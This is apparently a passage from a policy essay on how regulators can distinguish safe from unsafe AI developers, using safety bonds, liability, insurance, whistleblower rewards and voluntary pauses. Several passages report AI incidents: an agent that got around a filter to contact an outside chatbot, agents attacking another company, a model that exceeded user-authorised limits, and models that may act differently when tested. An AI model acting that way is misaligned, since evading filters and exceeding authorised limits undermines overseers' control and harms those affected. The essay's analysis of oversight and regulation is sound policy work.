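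More realistic tests would help, as would studying the model's internal workings while it takes them. The auditor can also examine what the model did in ordinary internal use, when it had less reason to think that anyone was testing it, which is another reason complete monitoring records are valuable. Nobody has a full solution, though. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

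### What the law asks for

Several governments now require developers to provide safety information, but most of the rules require only documents. The table also includes two California bills from 2025 and the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House.

| Rule | From | What it asks for | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, notice of serious incidents | Documents |
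| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, notice of incidents within 72 hours | Documents |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Testing, reduction of serious risks, security, reports of incidents | Documents, which the European Commission can check by evaluating a model |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Proposed in 2025 | Voluntary certification by private bodies that the state approves | Independently checked results |
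| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Proposed in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors | Information about auditors |
| White House accord | September 2026, voluntary | Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | A check with no defined standard |

None of these rules sets a minimum for safety spending. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest. It calls for companies to give the people who manage serious risks enough staff, money and computing power, but doesn't specify how much is enough. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations of the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

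The documents are better evidence than a budget figure because a developer takes a legal risk if they are false. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and about how a developer follows its own framework. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But a developer can truthfully describe a weak safeguard, and the state does not routinely check whether the safeguard was running.

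The developer also has some control over what the documents cover. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the California and EU rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released. It covers internal use in only some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

Courts can obtain evidence beyond what documents and invited evaluators provide, because they can order a company to produce internal messages and make its employees testify, though usually long after the harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

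Of the items in the table, only the White House accord includes a promise of an outside check from all the leading American developers. The accord is one page long and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how the reviews should work. A multiyear audit would satisfy it, but so might a few weeks of remote testing by an evaluator the developer chose, with the developer's lawyers approving the report.

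## Which commitments cost an unsafe developer more than a safe one?

An unsafe developer risks little by agreeing to an outside check if failing has no consequences. A regulator can add a *contingent cost*, which the developer bears only if it turns out to be unsafe or breaks a commitment. Unlike the cost of a safety team, which a developer pays whatever auditors find, a contingent cost falls mainly on unsafe developers, so a safe developer can expect to lose little by accepting it.

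A product warranty costs a bad manufacturer more than a good one. Suppose replacing a washing machine costs its manufacturer $400, and 2% of a good manufacturer's machines fail within five years, compared with 30% of a bad one's. A five-year warranty then costs the good manufacturer an average of $8 per machine and the bad one $120. If buyers will pay $50 more for a machine with a warranty, only the good manufacturer gains by offering it.

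Software companies mostly sell their products as-is and disclaim all liability in contracts that users have to accept, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*. But Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that AI may make warranties more useful. Once AI can produce a persuasive expert report for almost nothing, the report no longer shows that its author is competent, but a promise to pay if the report is wrong can still show this. In Bauer's model, this depends partly on how easily the client can prove a failure, and on whether the person checking the report relies on the same AI model as its author, because both may then make the same mistake.

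### Safety bonds

A regulator could ask developers for a bond. The developer deposits money, receives leniency, and gets the money back later unless the regulator finds that it was unsafe. In the earlier spending example, leniency was worth $40 million to a safe developer and $100 million to an unsafe one. Suppose a safe developer has a 5% chance of forfeiting its bond, because inspectors make mistakes and careful developers still have accidents, and an unsafe developer has a 50% chance. For a bond of *B* million dollars:

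- A safe developer expects to lose 0.05*B*, so it will post any bond below 800.
- An unsafe developer expects to lose 0.5*B*, so it will refuse any bond above 200.

Any bond between 200 and 800 therefore separates the safe developer from the unsafe one. A bond of 200 costs the safe developer 10 on average, while the cheapest safety spending that separated them cost it about 33. The regulator can also use forfeited bonds to compensate victims or pay for inspections.

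These figures ignore the cost of tying up the money. If a developer gives up a 5% return by leaving its deposit with the regulator for a year, the range shrinks to between about 182 and 400. The cheapest bond then costs the safe developer about 18, which is still well below 33.

Leniency is worth 2.5 times as much to the unsafe developer, so a bond can deter it without also deterring the safe developer only if the unsafe developer is more than 2.5 times as likely to forfeit the bond. The table shows how this condition can fail.

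| Change to the example | Bond needed to deter the unsafe developer | Largest bond the safe developer would post |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 |
| The regulator catches only 10% of unsafe developers | 1,000 | 800 |
| The regulator wrongly fails 25% of safe developers | 200 | 160 |
| The unsafe developer believes it is safe | 2,000 | 800 |

No bond works in the last three rows. The second row is a particular danger if leniency means fewer inspections, because the regulator then finds fewer of the violations that would trigger forfeiture. The regulator could offer faster approval instead, or use outside audits to detect violations. The third row could result from a vague definition of unsafe conduct. In the last row, the bond fails because it can reveal only what a developer believes about itself, and this developer is sincere but mistaken.

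A very large bond may be unenforceable if a private contract sets it. Bauer points to a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, under which a contractual payment is a penalty, and unenforceable in English courts, if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest. A statute could avoid this problem by setting the amount directly.

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a bond for companies that run AI agents. The company loses part of the bond if someone verifies that its agent caused harm. It cannot lose more than the bond while the agent stays within its authorised limits, but its liability has no cap outside them. The cap gives companies a reason to join, but it also means the bond may not cover all the harm an agent causes within its limits.

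### When a developer cannot pay

Suppose instead that developers promise to pay if they turn out to be unsafe, but neither can pay more than 150. The unsafe developer then expects to lose at most 75, however much it promises. It gains 100 from leniency, so it will make the promise. The safe developer will too, because it expects to lose at most 7.5. Requiring a deposit of 200 in advance would not separate them either, because neither could pay it and the regulator would shut out both.

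Legal liability has the same weakness. Making developers pay for the harm they cause should cost safe developers less, because they cause less harm. But under the ordinary rule of negligence, the victim has to show that the developer did not take reasonable care, which Hyperdimensional notes is hard to define in software development. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for *strict liability*, the rule for dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under that rule, the defendant's precautions do not matter, so a developer could not cite its safety budget as a defence.

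A law that makes every developer liable can discourage unsafe conduct, but developers reveal nothing about themselves by obeying it. A developer that voluntarily dropped liability disclaimers from its contracts would give regulators better evidence, as long as it could pay the claims.

Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages it owes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether AI developers could pay about $20 billion, which he took to be the upper limit of commercial insurance for one company. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but that such a bill might bankrupt many AI startups. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if investors provided more money. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $2 billion, and the company has since grown so much that a $20 billion claim would now threaten it less.

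But the harm could be far greater than $20 billion. If a catastrophe cost $1 trillion and the developer could pay at most $50 billion, liability would give it only 5% of the incentive to prevent the catastrophe that it would have if it had to pay for all the harm. Liability would give it no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He saw more potential in correcting problems such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence.

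Overconfidence weakens liability even when developers can pay. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer 50 but might cause harm of 1,000. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 2% expects to pay 20, so it releases the model. If the real chance is 10%, the expected harm is 100 and the release is a mistake. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) shows that charging developers for the harm they cause fails when they are more optimistic than society. The regulator cannot correct this with a higher charge because it does not know how optimistic each developer is.

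Their alternative has the regulator decide in two stages. The regulator first either approves an AI system for release or requires a test with a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to permit wider release or withdraw the system. The developer's optimism matters less because the regulator makes the decision. But the model assumes that nothing prevents withdrawal after the test, which would be false if someone had stolen the system or if it had already caused irreversible harm.

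### Insurance

Insurance can let a developer that has only 150 pay a claim of 200. The premium can also signal how safe the developer is, because it reflects the judgment of an outsider with money at stake. An insurer that could assess both developers accurately would charge the safe one about 10 and the unsafe one about 100 to cover the loss of 200, before adding its own costs.

The main weakness is *moral hazard*, meaning an insured developer has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay. Insurers can limit this by making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety rules. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly, and bases its premiums partly on the results.

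AI insurers don't have the records of past losses that would help them do this. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expected that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. Premiums for cyberattack insurance are typically 0.5% or less. He expected the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. A premium that is high because insurers know little about the risk does not help a regulator compare developers.

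Trout proposes that governments require the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. Governments would encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual help pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to watch one another. If the developers refused to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. This ban matters for signalling because a low premium from a developer's own subsidiary, like the developer's own opinion, is not independent evidence of safety.

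The requirement would still leave most of a very large loss uninsured. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would bear a tenth of a $20 billion loss and have little reason to price or prevent the rest. A mutual insurer might also set standards that suit its members. Trout works for an AI insurance company, but it did not fund his research.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

A regulator that pays employees for evidence of serious violations makes those violations harder to conceal. Employees of a safe developer have little to report, so the reward should be only a small burden on that developer.

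Suppose ten employees know about a concealed violation, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one will report it is about 40%. If a reward raises each employee's chance to 15%, the developer's chance of exposure rises to about 80%. A higher chance of exposure also lets the regulator ask for a smaller bond. If the chance were 80% instead of the 50% in the example, a bond of 125 would deter the unsafe developer, so the bond would separate the two developers even if neither could pay more than 150.

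A developer can lower the chance of being reported by telling fewer people about a violation. If only two employees know, the chance that someone reports it is 28% even with the reward. Many AI employees also own shares in their company, and a report could lower the shares' value. An employee with $5 million in shares is unlikely to risk them for a reward of $500,000.

Rewards can also attract false or trivial reports, which safe developers would have to spend time and money answering. If the reward is a share of the penalty, an employee may wait to report a violation until it becomes more serious. A regulator can usually reward only reports of rule-breaking, but some dangerous decisions in AI development may be legal.

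### A choice between audits and liability

A regulator could also let developers choose between kinds of regulation and learn from their choices. The economist Roland Fryer proposed this in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026. He objected that current rules impose the same paperwork on everyone and reveal almost nothing about which companies are dangerous.

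Fryer's two tracks let a company either open itself fully to a certified auditor and face lighter rules, or decline the audit and be strictly liable for the social cost of any harm. A safe company should prefer the audit because it has little to hide, and a risky one should prefer liability because an audit would expose it.

Suppose a company that fails the audit pays a fine of 200. As before, the safe developer has a 5% chance of failing and the unsafe one has a 50% chance. For simplicity, assume that companies on the audited track pay no damages. A catastrophe would cost 6,000, and its probability is 1 in 300 for the safe developer and 1 in 100 for the unsafe one.

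| Developer | Expected cost of the audited track | Expected cost of the liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 20 | Audit |
| Unsafe | 100 | 60 | Liability |
| Safe, can pay at most 150 | 7.5 | 0.5 | Liability |
| Unsafe, can pay at most 150 | 75 | 1.5 | Liability |

The menu separates safe developers from unsafe ones only if they can pay for the harm they cause. If they can't, both types choose the liability track, because most of the loss would fall on other people. The regulator could prevent this by requiring developers on that track to insure the full 6,000, but insurers may not be willing to sell such coverage.

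Even if companies can pay, a developer that does not know whether its system is safe may choose the wrong track in good faith. A developer that is safe when it chooses the audited track may also lower its standards later, so the regulator would have to repeat the audits.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar scheme, in which each company that enters a market pays a fee and chooses a licence that lets it earn more if its system does well on tests. The fee works like a bond, because companies that expect good results expect to earn it back and the others stay out of the market. The regulator sees only how the system behaves on a limited number of tests.

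Whether the scheme can exclude every company that breaks the rules and admit every one that follows them depends on how the regulator defines failure. Singh and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, the definition must count any random mixture of failing systems as failing too. Suppose a rule requires at least 70% accuracy for both men and women. One system scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores the reverse. A company that picks one of them at random for each user averages 75% for both groups and passes without improving either system. The regulator can prohibit such mixtures, but if it sees only the results, it will also exclude a company whose single system scores 75% for both groups.

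A regulator that requires developers to pass several separate safety tests could have the same problem. The weakness is in the rule, so a safety budget would not affect it.

### Early access for defenders

A developer whose model can find security flaws can give it first to people who will repair them. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models how a government should combine this head start with liability. In the paper, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown weaknesses in the bank's software. The bank repairs those it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in.

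Early access gives the bank time to repair its software, and liability for a breach gives it a reason to do so. But full liability is not always best. If the attacker expects quick repairs, it attacks sooner, so the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start justifies the same or higher liability, because the bank can make repairs while the attacker still has no access. But it also makes other users wait. Depending on how valuable the model is to them, the best policy may be to withhold it, release it in stages or release it at once.

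In Gans's model, the bank is liable, so liability gives the AI developer no reason to be careful. The developer might deserve some of the liability if it released its AI too early or let an attacker steal it. A regulator also cannot use Gans's model to judge whether a developer that stages its release is safe, because the best policy depends on the AI's value and danger, not on the developer's character.

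*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a developer that chooses its own strategy for releasing an AI model. The model speeds up attackers more than defenders, because attackers only have to turn a flaw into a weapon, while defenders have to build and test a repair. With estimates for recent advanced models, the developer chooses to give defenders early access in 80% to 95% of simulations. If early access is usually in a developer's own interest, an unsafe developer may well offer it too.

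### Committing to a signal in advance

A signal does not have to be expensive if the sender decides how to use it before learning its own type. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) show this in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* for a state that wants to deter an attack. The state may turn out to be willing or unwilling to fight for a territory, and its rival cannot tell which.

In the first case, a state already knows whether it is willing to fight for a territory. An unwilling state values the territory at 80, and a rival certain of a fight would stay away half the time. Pretending to be willing is therefore worth 40 to an unwilling state, so a willing state has to spend 40 on something like military exercises to distinguish itself.

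Now suppose the state adopts a binding rule before it learns whether it is willing to fight. The rule requires it to hold an exercise costing 1 if it is willing, and forbids any exercise if it is not. An unwilling state then cannot copy a willing one, so rivals can learn as much from an exercise costing 1 as they previously learned from one costing 40.

The rule can also reverse the signal's usual meaning. If the state has a 70% chance of being willing to fight, it saves money by holding the exercise only when it is unwilling. The average cost falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and rivals who see no exercise learn that the state will fight. Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce such rules. They leave open what would happen if the state could sometimes override the rules.

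Before training a model, an AI developer could similarly give an outside evaluator the right to run agreed safety tests and publish a warning if the model fails. The regulator could then treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety. Suppose the regulator will inspect the developer unless it has good evidence of safety, and the developer thinks its model has a 70% chance of being safe. The arrangement gives the developer a 70% chance of leniency worth 40, or 28 on average, and publishing a warning costs almost nothing.

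This arrangement works only if the developer cannot suppress the warning, since escaping inspection would be worth 100 to it if the model were unsafe. The developer also has to agree before it knows the result. If it already knows its model is dangerous, it will refuse, so a regulator might have to require the arrangement before training begins. A developer that expects leniency without any evidence also has no reason to volunteer.

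Anthropic's agreement with METR has some of these features, because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication before it knew what METR would find. But METR chooses what to investigate and how to interpret it, so the agreement does not specify what METR will say about a given result. A developer can also stop inviting an evaluator, so the commitment is weaker than a law.

### Promises that a developer can withdraw

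A public promise constrains a developer only if breaking it carries a large penalty. In Sawada and colleagues' model, when the penalty for backing down is too small, states unwilling to fight bluff by making the same threats as willing ones. Their rivals then learn less from the threats and test some states that will fight.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models competing AI developers that can work safely or cut corners to go faster. They can also promise one another to work safely, but some, called mimics, make the promise and cut corners anyway.

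The promises work only if the other developer or an outside institution punishes developers that break them. Those that never promised face no punishment. Han and colleagues consider this an advantage over punishing everyone who takes risks, because some risks are worth taking. For instance, if cutting corners makes developers 1.5 times as fast, they do better as a group by cutting corners whenever the chance of a disaster is below one in three. But the model counts only the developers' own losses from a disaster. If it also counted the harm to everyone else, fewer risks would be worth taking.

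Anthropic's pledge to pause had no such sanction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main public safety framework, committed it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge in a new version on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the company made the change to avoid slowing its development.

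The case for the change is serious. If a company without a lead stops alone, its competitors continue, and the public may face the same dangers from a less careful developer. An unconditional promise is also of little use if the company would abandon it under pressure, so a narrower one may be more honest. But Anthropic now has to judge whether its lead is significant, and outsiders cannot easily check this. The promise also constrains Anthropic least in a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip safety work.

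A regulator that had relied on the original pledge could not have held Anthropic to it. California's fines apply only when a developer fails to follow its published framework, so a developer that rewrites the framework first seems to owe nothing. The pledge would have bound Anthropic more tightly if the company had deposited money that it would lose by withdrawing the pledge without, say, two years' notice. The deposit would have had to grow with the company, because pausing becomes more expensive as revenue rises.

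### Pauses and withheld releases

A developer that pauses training or withholds a model gives up revenue, so its restraint seems more convincing than a promise. Whether that restraint distinguishes safe developers from unsafe ones depends on what each expected to lose by continuing.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer 50. Before any incident, an unsafe developer expects to lose only 10 from penalties and reduced trust, so it releases the model. A safe developer withholds it because it also cares about harm to other people. After a serious incident, regulators and customers watch more closely, and either developer would expect to lose 70 from a release. Both would then withhold the model, so regulators could no longer tell them apart by that decision.

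OpenAI's restraint in 2026 mostly came after incidents. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it announced it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September an agent in a training run got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it was pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. These pauses probably delayed its work and cost it money, but a developer that cared only about its reputation and legal risks might have done the same.

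Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised. This is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI cares about safety, because the test results were private and the company might have played them down. But this decision, too, came after the summer's incidents, and OpenAI also had a commercial reason to delay, since few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

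Anthropic was under less outside pressure when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. Just Security emphasises that no regulator had the authority to demand this. The company also committed $100 million to help the partners with access strengthen their defences. By contrast, Lawfare reports that in June the US government banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Revenue the companies lost because of a government order is not evidence about their intentions.

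Even the April decision could have had commercial motives. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that Anthropic has used the model's hacking abilities to justify wider controls on releases. Its author reports producing similar findings with less capable models, including one that anyone can download, using software he wrote to organise the work. If he is right, withholding Mythos protected the public less than it seemed to, while wider controls could burden Anthropic's competitors. But this is one person's experiment, and a model that finds the same flaws faster or with less expert help can still be more dangerous.

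Restraint after an incident can still be useful to a regulator, because not every developer will show it. If a developer carried on as before after its agents had attacked another company, that would be strong evidence that it was unsafe. The regulator can also look at how a pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but it alone decides when that is, so competition could shorten the pause without outsiders noticing. Such a pause would be harder for an unsafe developer to copy if the developer had to name the safeguards at the start and wait for an outside evaluator to confirm that they worked.
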